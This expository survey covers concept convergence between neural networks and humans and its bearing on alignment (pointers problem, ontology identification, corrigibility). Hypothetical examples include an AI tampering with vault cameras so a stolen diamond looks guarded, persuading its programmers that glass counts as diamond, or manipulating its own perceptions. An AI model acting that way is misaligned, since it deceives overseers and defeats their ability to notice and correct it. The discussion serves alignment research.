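Uniqueness is a substantial assumption. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies embedded deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, and finds that most of the optimal solutions for such a network do not agree with each other, so any agreement between these networks has to come from how training selects among the solutions. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for certain JEPAs, under a further mathematical condition on the pairs.

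They also prove that disagreement stays small when the two sets of pairs differ only slightly, and they extend the theory to accidental details, such as a photograph's viewpoint or a caption's wording. Two crops of one photograph share its viewpoint, so a network trained on crops may use part of its vector to represent viewpoint. No caption network can match that part, because two captions by different people share only the scene. A language model learns from a passage and its continuation, which share an author's style, so by this reasoning it should only partly agree with vision models.

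The experiments support this. On the Wikipedia pictures, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for agreement with the vision model DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. The JEPA was trained on pairs of different descriptions of the same web image. An AI captioner had written two of the three descriptions of each image, so the text depended partly on what a vision model can detect. The AI captions cannot fully explain the result, because a smaller JEPA trained on the same texts scored 0.108 with pairs of descriptions but only 0.053 with altered copies of a single description. Even the best text JEPA, however, shared fewer than two of its ten nearest neighbors with DINOv2.

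### What agreement shows

Nearest neighbors, like angles, depend on which changes to the vectors count as mere redescription. Yao and colleagues want every claim to state that choice. Suppose that a horse's vector differs from a zebra's only by 2 in the first coordinate, and from a teapot's only by 3 in the second. The zebra is the horse's nearest neighbor. If we double the first coordinate, the differences become 4 and 3, and the teapot becomes the nearest neighbor. Rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve nearest neighbors, but stretching one coordinate may not.

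Balestriero and LeCun show that learning to predict the next word perfectly determines a language model's final vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch the space, which can change which vectors are nearest neighbors. Two models could therefore make identical predictions and have different neighbors. If their neighbors match anyway, something other than the predictions must explain it, perhaps training's tendency to find simple solutions.

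Agreement between networks also doesn't show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when an agent sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. A second agent that makes the same mistakes will agree perfectly with the first, but this won't show which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. For instance, if the state makes a robot throw a ball and wait for it to come back, that would be evidence for "dog".

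They cite Gröger's findings as a practical example of the problem, but calibration addresses a different one. Shuffling the captions measures how much unrelated networks agree by chance. If two vision models both recognize cows by the grass around them, shuffling the pictures for one model would destroy this agreement, just as it would destroy agreement about the cows themselves. Calibration would therefore not remove the agreement that comes from the shared shortcut.

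The theorem about JEPAs does not exclude shared shortcuts either. In a November follow-up, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) explain that the "world" in their theory is whatever both media record. If photographs carry a watermark and their captions name the website it belongs to, the watermark is part of the world. They also prove that an existing network limits how closely any network for another medium can match it. If a vision model represents color and the captions never mention or imply it, no text model can match the vision model's representation of color, however many examples it gets.

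So even perfect convergence would produce only the part of several personal ontologies that rests on shared information, not a universal ontology in the sense of one whose concepts can use any fact about the world. Most of the pictures and texts in these experiments come from the web, where people chose what to photograph and write about, so this shared part may reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world.

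Some agreement reflects training choices. Balestriero and LeCun's first paper trained one vision network on different frames of short videos and another on crops of single frames. DINOv2, which was also trained on crops, agreed more with the crop-trained network (0.144 versus 0.132), although training on different frames produced more agreement with text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network, so the models and their size are unlikely to explain agreement fully. It also reports that researchers have no consensus on what representations converge to.

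The results are mildly encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Networks with different training agree far more than chance, and better networks agree more. But the hypothesis predicts shared concepts, and so far the evidence for agreement between vision and language models mainly concerns which items they represent as similar.

### Whether a network has a single set of concepts

Before asking whether two networks have the same concepts, one might want to list the concepts of each. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features, each one a direction in the network's space. It approximates every activity pattern *h* as a sum

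*h* ≈ *b* + *x*₁W₁ + *x*₂W₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, the W's are the features and the *x*'s are their strengths. A penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that only a few features describe each input.

The same activity can have several good dictionaries. Suppose a network represents colored shapes by adding a direction for color to a direction for shape. With ten colors and ten shapes, one dictionary has 20 features, such as "red" and "circle", and uses two of them for each picture. Another has 100 features, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and uses one for each picture. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly. Most people would say the first dictionary describes the network better, but the second incurs a smaller penalty because it uses fewer features for each picture. An autoencoder with room for only 20 features could not learn the second dictionary. Whether the network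 seems to have a concept of red can therefore depend on the dictionary size a researcher chooses.

Yao and colleagues explain why the mathematics leaves this freedom. Without a penalty, one can mix the features and adjust their strengths so that the sum stays the same. The penalty rules out most mixtures but does not in general leave just one dictionary. The outcome also depends on how the autoencoder measures its errors. It normally uses ordinary distance, so stretching the network's space can change which dictionary is best. In 2025, Leask and colleagues reported evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find a single set of units.

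Networks can therefore agree about neighbors without having matching lists of features. This resembles Eisenstat's result that two agents' latent variables may correspond only as collections. If a researcher describes one network with the small dictionary and an identical copy with the large one, "red" in the first will correspond to a collection of ten features in the second, one for each shape.

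## Concepts that one side does not have

Someone who uses the dictionary of 100 colored shapes has no feature for "red", but can still define it by listing the red shapes ("red circle or red square or ..."). Other missing concepts are harder to supply. An agent might be able to learn one but not define it briefly, or might be unable to hold it at all.

Faces are an everyday example of concepts that people can learn but not define. Most people learn to recognize a new colleague within minutes, but few could describe the colleague's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. People may never learn some other concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight changes that make a network respond completely differently.

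An agent may be able to define a concept without being able to use it. For example, "a photograph with an odd number of dark pixels" is clear enough, but nobody can tell by looking whether a photograph fits that description, though anyone could check with a computer. Whether an agent can have a concept therefore depends on which tools we let it use.

Failure to learn a concept is weak evidence that an agent can't hold it, because the teaching may have been poor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably infer a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a machine had worked out.

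The same caution applies to machines. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tried to teach a general vision-language model to find objects in specialized pictures, using ten labeled images for each subject. On medical images, the model scored below 1 out of 100, whether the researchers trained a few extra prompt tokens or adjusted the model's weights. A specialist detector trained on the same images scored 35.3, so the images contained enough information for some learner. The paper concludes that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge. More images or fuller retraining might have supplied it.

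The evidence would be better if several ways of teaching failed on one concept but worked on others of similar complexity. The most convincing evidence would be a reason why the learner must fail, as Anna must when she tries to tell red apples from red wax ones. Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a concept nobody can translate, but with a machine we can at least test whether some internal state controls its choices.

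### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers can read many human chess concepts from its network, although it never saw a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the deeper layers of a network, which are closer to its choice of move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%.

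Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's representation space. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and the team compared the one it preferred with worse ones it had considered. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of a preferred and a worse continuation, then *v* must satisfy

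*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. In other words, *v* measures something that the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method favors those in which most of the numbers are zero.

The team took its positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. It then applied two filters:

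- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. The team compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. It kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better copy. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

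Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter selects concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, so it may select an idea that a grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts and first attempted four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

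| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could profitably give up the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, but warn that their description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

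Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls had been equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would have been rises about 5% of the time. The team reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests, because these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts.

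The cause of the improvement is less clear. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to settle the question, but only the machine student had such a comparison. Results from four people can show that some experts get better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing examples, but not how many players would, or that the four acquired these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

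*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reported less encouraging results. It compared people who learned an information-seeking strategy on their own with people who were given explanations by a machine or by experts, and concluded that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach the strategy. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes games as a rare case in which machine discoveries have shaped how people solve problems.

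### New words for machine concepts

The chess study taught by example and so avoided having to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for such concepts. They concede that a description may exist for any concept, though perhaps a very long one, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could hardly form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

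A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that what it tracked might differ from the human concept of sentiment.

Researchers add a word to a language model by training a new embedding for it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them out of 5. They then trained a word for "good" in Gemma's sense on the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

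Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model can explain a word it has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, they trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or one sentence long. Each word had 2,100 training examples, which contained requests for that kind of answer but no definition of the word. They then asked the model twelve questions about the word and had a second model condense the replies into an explanation. To test the explanation, they used it in place of the word in new requests.

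The scores below measure how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each method closed. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
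| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of Gemma's synonyms changed how models answered but made no sense to people. In an earlier trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of another model's answers, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

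An explanation can score highly without being accurate. The explanation for wrong answers recommended random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals, which prevent correct answers but are not what "wrong" means. The second model may also have responded to how the replies were written rather than to what they said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

Most of these concepts were familiar to people, which made the results easy to check. A less familiar one covered answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than to an ordinary answer. With a new word for this concept, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples in its prompt.

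In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) tried the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. A word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and one for answers suited to children closed 69.2%. Using both words together reduced the second figure to 23.4%, which is a problem for a proposal in which words are useful because they combine. When the team asked about the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes made up words, including "poornessily".

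Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a similar method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* to find a meaning that people could not see in the data. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Training another model on such numbers can give it the same preference. They then trained 128 artificial tokens on the numbers and asked the model to put the tokens into words. The model often produced stock phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while methods that searched directly for a suitable text never did. However, the hidden concept was an ordinary human one, so the experiment does not show that a model could explain a concept people lack.

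### Teaching a model a new concept

People can also try to give a model a concept it lacks. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new token on definitions alone. One concept was recasting, in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the pupil's sentence correctly, without pointing out the mistake. The table shows how a model with eight billion parameters responded to real pupils' answers.

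| Instruction | Recast answers with mistakes | "Corrected" answers without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| The new token | 62% | 54% |
| The full definitions in the prompt | 94% | 90% |

The token conveyed the technique better than the ordinary word did, but it didn't convey when to use it. The full definitions were even worse at this. For example, when a pupil correctly wrote "she's 14 years old", the model given the definitions replied, "She's fourteen years old".

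Recasting may have appeared in the model's training data, so Sastre and Rosá also invented a landmark in Montevideo, the Austral Tower, and trained a token on a 35-page article about it. The model could produce jokes about the tower and analogies with it, but it made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. A token trained on an article about the Eiffel Tower gave accurate answers, presumably because the model had already learned the facts. A single token therefore seems to work well for selecting and combining what a model has already learned, but not for storing new details. Retraining the whole model might work better.

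When a model learns a concept from pictures, it may not represent that concept near any of its words. *Your Model Already Knows* withheld an object's name and trained tokens to stand in for it. The tokens ended up close to the model's representations of pieces of pictures showing the object, but the words nearest to them hardly changed during training. The model could still help turn such tokens into written instructions, which worked about as well as those from the best prompt-search method.

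### Telling a concept from a simplified substitute

In all these experiments, the learner may acquire only a simplified substitute made from concepts it already had. For example, a grandmaster might have learned only to "look for a quiet move before the natural one". If this rule picked AlphaZero's move in 90% of the positions for some concept, a player who knew only the rule would solve all four puzzles in a new set about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A test of that size could therefore easily fail to distinguish knowing the rule from knowing the concept.

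A better test would use positions in which the rule and the concept lead to different moves. The grandmasters wrote down their reasoning, which could be used to find rules to test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring how well people understand a machine concept by how well they predict the machine's judgments on new cases, and having the machine quiz them to find gaps in their understanding.

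Gradually changing one case can also locate the edge of a concept. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) pairs a made-up word with a picture of a new object, alters the object step by step, and checks whether models and people still use the word. If they stop at different points, their concepts differ even though they agreed about the original. *Seeing Before Naming* (2026) tries to prevent one kind of substitute during training by moving the name of an unfamiliar category from one description to another, so that the model has to attach the meaning to the name and not to its surroundings.

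A new concept may also change how old ones relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (2026) argues that some machine concepts contradict the relations people expect among their existing concepts, as scientific discoveries sometimes do. Someone who has really learned such a concept should therefore judge some familiar cases differently. A chess player, for example, might stop treating material and king safety as reliable guides in certain positions. A substitute defined in terms of the old concepts would not change those judgments.

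A direction that researchers extract from a network could be a substitute for what the network uses. Sutter's team found coordinates in Llama that could control the model's sums, although the model hardly relied on them. Researchers could check for this in AlphaZero by deleting a chess direction and seeing whether the network still finds the same plans.

People can talk easily about penguins without having identical concepts of them, so translating a concept between agents should not require a perfect match. A chess player can benefit from a rough version of one of AlphaZero's concepts. Predicting what a machine will do in unfamiliar conditions requires a more accurate version, because a rule learned from typical cases may fail there without warning.

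## Goals stated in human concepts and pursued in an AI's

A person states an AI's goal in human concepts, but the AI has to pursue it using its own. Suppose someone wants an AI to keep a diamond safe in a vault. The owner thinks of the diamond as an object that is either there or not, while the AI may model the vault as camera images, weights and patterns of heat, with nothing labeled "diamond". The goal has to be matched to something in that model, and a slightly wrong match can be harmful because the AI will pursue whatever the goal is matched to.

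### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds based on pictures. In one world a genocide is under way in a remote country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. Pictures from another world include a news report about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low, so the AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

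Human values are about things like trees, other people and happiness, which are latent variables in people's models of the world. Some of these variables have no counterpart outside the model, so an AI can't always pursue a person's goals by aiming at what is true instead of what the person believes. For example, someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to really be happy, not just to believe that they are. But if there are no ghosts, an AI with an accurate model has nothing to aim at. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, a person's latent variables refer to, if any.

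Watching what people do is not enough to translate their goals into an AI's concepts. Even an ideal decision maker's behavior reflects its estimates rather than the truth. And if nothing a person does can affect a stranger's happiness, their choices can't reveal how much they care about it. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions is also inadequate, because they can't foresee most of the consequences. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted those of a premodern thinker.

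An AI that plans with a person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own, better model may lack the variables that the person's goals depend on.

The mismatch can be written as one of types. A utility function gives each state a number for how good it is, and a person's utility function U_H applies to states of the person's own model. The AI predicts states of a different model, so it can't use U_H until it has a map τ that turns each AI state *s* into a human state:

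U_A(*s*) = U_H(τ(*s*)).

Suppose the owner gives "the diamond is in the vault" a value of 1 and "the diamond is gone" a value of 0. The table compares two possible maps for an AI whose model has four states.

| State in the AI's model | Value if τ follows the diamond | Value if τ follows the owner's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, camera working | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0 | 0 |
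| Diamond gone, camera replaying an old recording | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond in the vault, camera showing a faked empty vault | 1 | 0 |

The two maps give the same values while the camera works, so we couldn't use records of ordinary days to distinguish them. Under the second map, letting a thief take the diamond and replaying an old recording has the same value as guarding it.

The second map can be introduced without anyone choosing it. If a company trains an AI on people's ratings of videos, each rating already combines the raters' values with a map from the video to what they think is happening in it. With a better theory of human bias, the company could recover the values from the ratings, but those values would still apply to states described in human concepts, and the AI would still need a τ to translate between those concepts and its own.

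### Faithful and trivial translation

The LessWrong post that contrasted personal with universal ontologies in 2024 also used them to define alignment. An AI is partially aligned with a person if four conditions hold:

1. The person values a concept P_H in their personal ontology.
2. The AI is optimizing for a concept P_A in its own personal ontology.
3. Some universal concept U is a faithful translation of P_H.
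4. The same U has a robust correspondence with P_A.

The AI is fully aligned if this holds for every personal concept the person values and the AI gives those concepts the same priorities as the person does.

In the diamond example, P_H is the owner's rule for judging, from what they see and hear, whether the diamond is in the vault. U is the diamond actually being there, and P_A is whatever combination of readings the AI relies on. An AI that detects the diamond reliably but pursues something else fails the second condition. An AI that relies only on weight fails the fourth, since a lump of glass can weigh the same. P_A need not resemble P_H, since the AI could use X-ray measurements that the owner has never heard of.

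The third condition is the difficult one. U could simply be the set of all states of the world in which the owner's rule returns yes. This trivial translation agrees with the rule in every possible case by definition, but it includes states with a convincing glass fake or a replayed recording, which the owner does not want. As with "water" in the Twin Earth story, the universal concept that fits best is not the one the person means.

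The post acknowledges that it doesn't define "faithful". Its definition of alignment requires only that some suitable U exist, so if any translation could count as faithful, an AI that filled the vault with glass would be aligned, with "diamond or glass" as its U. The definition also implies that if nothing real is a faithful translation of "happy ghosts", no AI can be fully aligned with someone who values them, however well it treats that person. One could ask instead what the person would want if they learned that ghosts don't exist, but that would replace the goal rather than translate it.

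The definition is still useful for telling failures apart. Better sensors can repair a weak correspondence between P_A and U, but they cannot correct a wrong U. Researchers can also study the other conditions in cases where everyone agrees on the translation, as work on eliciting latent knowledge does with the diamond. Under this definition, alignment depends on circumstances because robustness does. An AI that is aligned while the cameras are out of its reach may stop being aligned once it learns to control them.

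### When the AI's ontology changes

A correctly translated goal can lose its meaning when the agent adopts a new model of the world. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal over the agent's perceptions would avoid the problem, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same. De Blanc rejected this because the agent might then manipulate its perceptions instead of changing the world.

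De Blanc's alternative was to translate the goal automatically, with a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one:

U_new(*s*) = U_old(φ(*s*)).

In the corridor example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It then discovers that the corridor has five.

De Blanc's program looks for φ, together with a map back, such that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To simulate a step to the right in the new model, it translates the agent's position into the old model, takes the step there, and translates the result back. It penalizes any difference between this result and the new model's own prediction, and does the same for every action in both directions. It also penalizes differences in what the two models expect the agent to see. Because five positions don't fit into four, the maps can give probabilities.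 The best result from ten runs was:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave position 4 a value of 1 and the rest 0. The translated goal gives the new position 5 a value of 1 and the rest 0, so the agent walks to the real right end, as hoped.

Other goals translate less well. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent to stand at the third position from the left, which in the old corridor was also the second from the right. The same map gives a value of 1 to position 4 in the new corridor and about a half to position 3, so the agent goes to position 4, the second from the right. The designer may or may not have meant that, and the structure of the two models is not enough to tell.

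Colthurst (2013) objected that a translated utility function can jump suddenly between positions that hardly differ. Someone replied on LessWrong that φ gives probabilities, so averaging can smooth the jumps. For example, if the old positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. De Blanc conceded that the method is ad hoc and works only for models with finitely many states and for an agent that keeps the same sensors and actions. He also conceded that it becomes impractical for large models, and that even in the corridor the search often got stuck on inferior maps.

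Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that goes wrong even though it cannot have such a crisis. The agent has unlimited computing power and tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know nothing of nuclear physics, so the agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside this simulation. Its goal is still well defined, but pursuing it doesn't produce the diamonds its programmers wanted.

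A more flexible agent would redefine carbon as anything whose nucleus has six protons. According to Arbital, there was no known general formula for this step, and the old goal leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written in terms of indivisible atoms doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are persons once we know that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share with us. Anatomy alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what we care about.

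*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that extending almost any concept to new cases takes knowledge of this kind. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules are now the mirror images of those in ordinary food, so it starves. Rotating the dog would have done no harm, and neither would mirroring a diamond. A system has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to know which changes matter for each. Commenters replied that the system could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases and choose plans that avoid them. That works when the system can tell that a case is strange. But an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy, and so might an AI that learned what "healthy" means from the owner.

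In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the ontology identification problem is several problems, some much easier than others. Translation is straightforward when a law connects the old concept with the new ones, as the molecular theory of heat does for temperature. De Blanc's temperature-keeping machine may be such a case, especially as temperature is approximately a natural latent. Goals that depend on context are harder to translate. For example, pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. A goal such as finding one's sister has no translation if one has no sister.

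Pärnpuu also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of the dangers. Armstrong thought a crisis would be most dangerous if it added a lot of noise to the goal, because people would have trouble noticing the change. A completely scrambled goal that the AI cannot influence is near the bottom of his ranking.

A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the diamond example is misleading because it tempts people to write the goal into the AI's model by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real goals. An AI that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning to find programmers under a new physics. The objection is strong for systems that learn their concepts from data, as today's do. It makes the new physics problem less pressing, but not the vault problem, because an AI can also learn from experience to track what the owner believes.

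### How much is likely to translate

Researchers disagree about how different an AI's concepts will be from human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his larger disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, to this question. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are alien "on a staggering scale". Wentworth reasons that if human concepts had no usable translation into a powerful AI's ontology, people could not give it their values or even reliable instructions. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fit its own concept of a human, which might be something that took fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate in that case.

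Wentworth instead expects most human concepts to have a fairly short translation, in line with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. A tree is a pattern that recurs in many places, and an observer who studies one tree learns about others, so even an alien mind would have a use for the concept. A short translation leaves the AI's designers less to get wrong. If the translation of "human" were extremely long, they would have to get every detail of it into the AI.

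Yudkowsky's reply, posted as a comment, is less sweeping than the original statement. An AI might well have thoughts about electrons, because these help anyone predict the world. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern action, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, an AI with nothing like mental effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". Human values are heavily reflective, since much of what people want concerns how they feel and how much control they have over their future.

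Another commenter answered that an AI which predicts people has to represent what they value, whether or not it shares those values. That seems right, and for an AI trained on human writing it should also apply to "easy to understand", since people use that phrase constantly. But it only guarantees that the AI has a concept of human values, not that its goals are attached to that concept. Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in a chosen direction, even if a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much there, because he also had little hope that ordinary training would do it.

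The experiments on whether neural networks converge don't show which of the two views is right, because they mostly concerned visible things, and Yudkowsky, too, expects agreement about those.

If a complete translation is out of reach, people might instead correct the AI as it goes along. The most ambitious version of this idea is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people change its goals or switch it off. Its appeal is that designers would have to translate only a few concepts, such as "the people in charge" and "correction", and people could fix the rest later. According to Wentworth, one of Yudkowsky's hopes is that corrigibility might be natural enough to translate even into a very alien ontology, but in his reply Yudkowsky puts it among the heavily reflective concepts.

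Arbital considers an agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. But "programmer" is also a concept, and an agent that learned to recognize programmers as arrangements of indivisible atoms may no longer find any once it discovers that atoms have parts. The agent also has to treat what the programmers meant as a settled fact about the past. Otherwise it could make its task easier by persuading them that glass is a kind of diamond. And people can correct only what they notice, so a diamond owner who sees the old recording has no reason to intervene.

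*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes a division of labor in place of a single correct ontology. People decide which lasting things a scene contains, and the machine infers the events that happen to them. The owner would say what counts as the diamond, and the AI would work out whether someone was stealing it. The paper gives people this role because they are accountable for the result, not because machines are incapable of it. This seems a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the AI must still work out which of its own variables correspond to what the owner calls the diamond.

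### Inferring what people want from what they do

Mistakes about concepts can produce mistakes about values even in a simple setting. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice assumes it is locked and goes to the restaurant. An observer who doesn't know she assumed this concludes that she prefers fast food.

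Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring goals from behavior, makes the observer's mistake. It asks which rewards R would best explain a path ζ, on the assumption that the person knows how the world works. The team's alternative infers the rewards together with the person's simplified picture of the world, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

Suppose Alice may or may not prefer the bakery to the restaurant, and may or may not know about unlocked buildings, with all four combinations equally likely. She always goes to the place she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. Her walk to the restaurant rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows about unlocked buildings, so the chance that she prefers the bakery falls from one half to one third. If she then goes to a bakery on an open street when she could have gone to the restaurant, she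 must prefer the bakery and not have known about unlocked buildings on the first trip. The standard method doesn't include this possibility, so it has to treat one of the two trips as a mistake.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in three mazes, where some walkers did not notice gaps in the obstacles. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but reached it in only one maze, because the route in the other two led through gaps. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred the pink one.

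They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% identified the right goal, compared with 98–99% in the other three. The instructions had explained that some walkers might overlook the gaps, so this is evidence that people can reason about another person's concepts when prompted, but not that they usually do. The researchers had also told the joint method exactly which feature walkers might miss, an advantage no real system would have. They acknowledge that a hand-built list of such features would not be enough in the real world.

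The team also gives an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

γ R_max *d* / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest possible reward, *d* measures how far the person's picture is from the truth, and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If R_max is 1 and *d* is 0.1, the limit on the loss is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 990 for γ = 0.99. But when γ = 0.99, no two plans can differ by more than 200 in total reward, so the limit is no guide to the actual loss. The experiment gives better evidence than the formula does that ignoring someone's concepts can reverse a conclusion about what they want.

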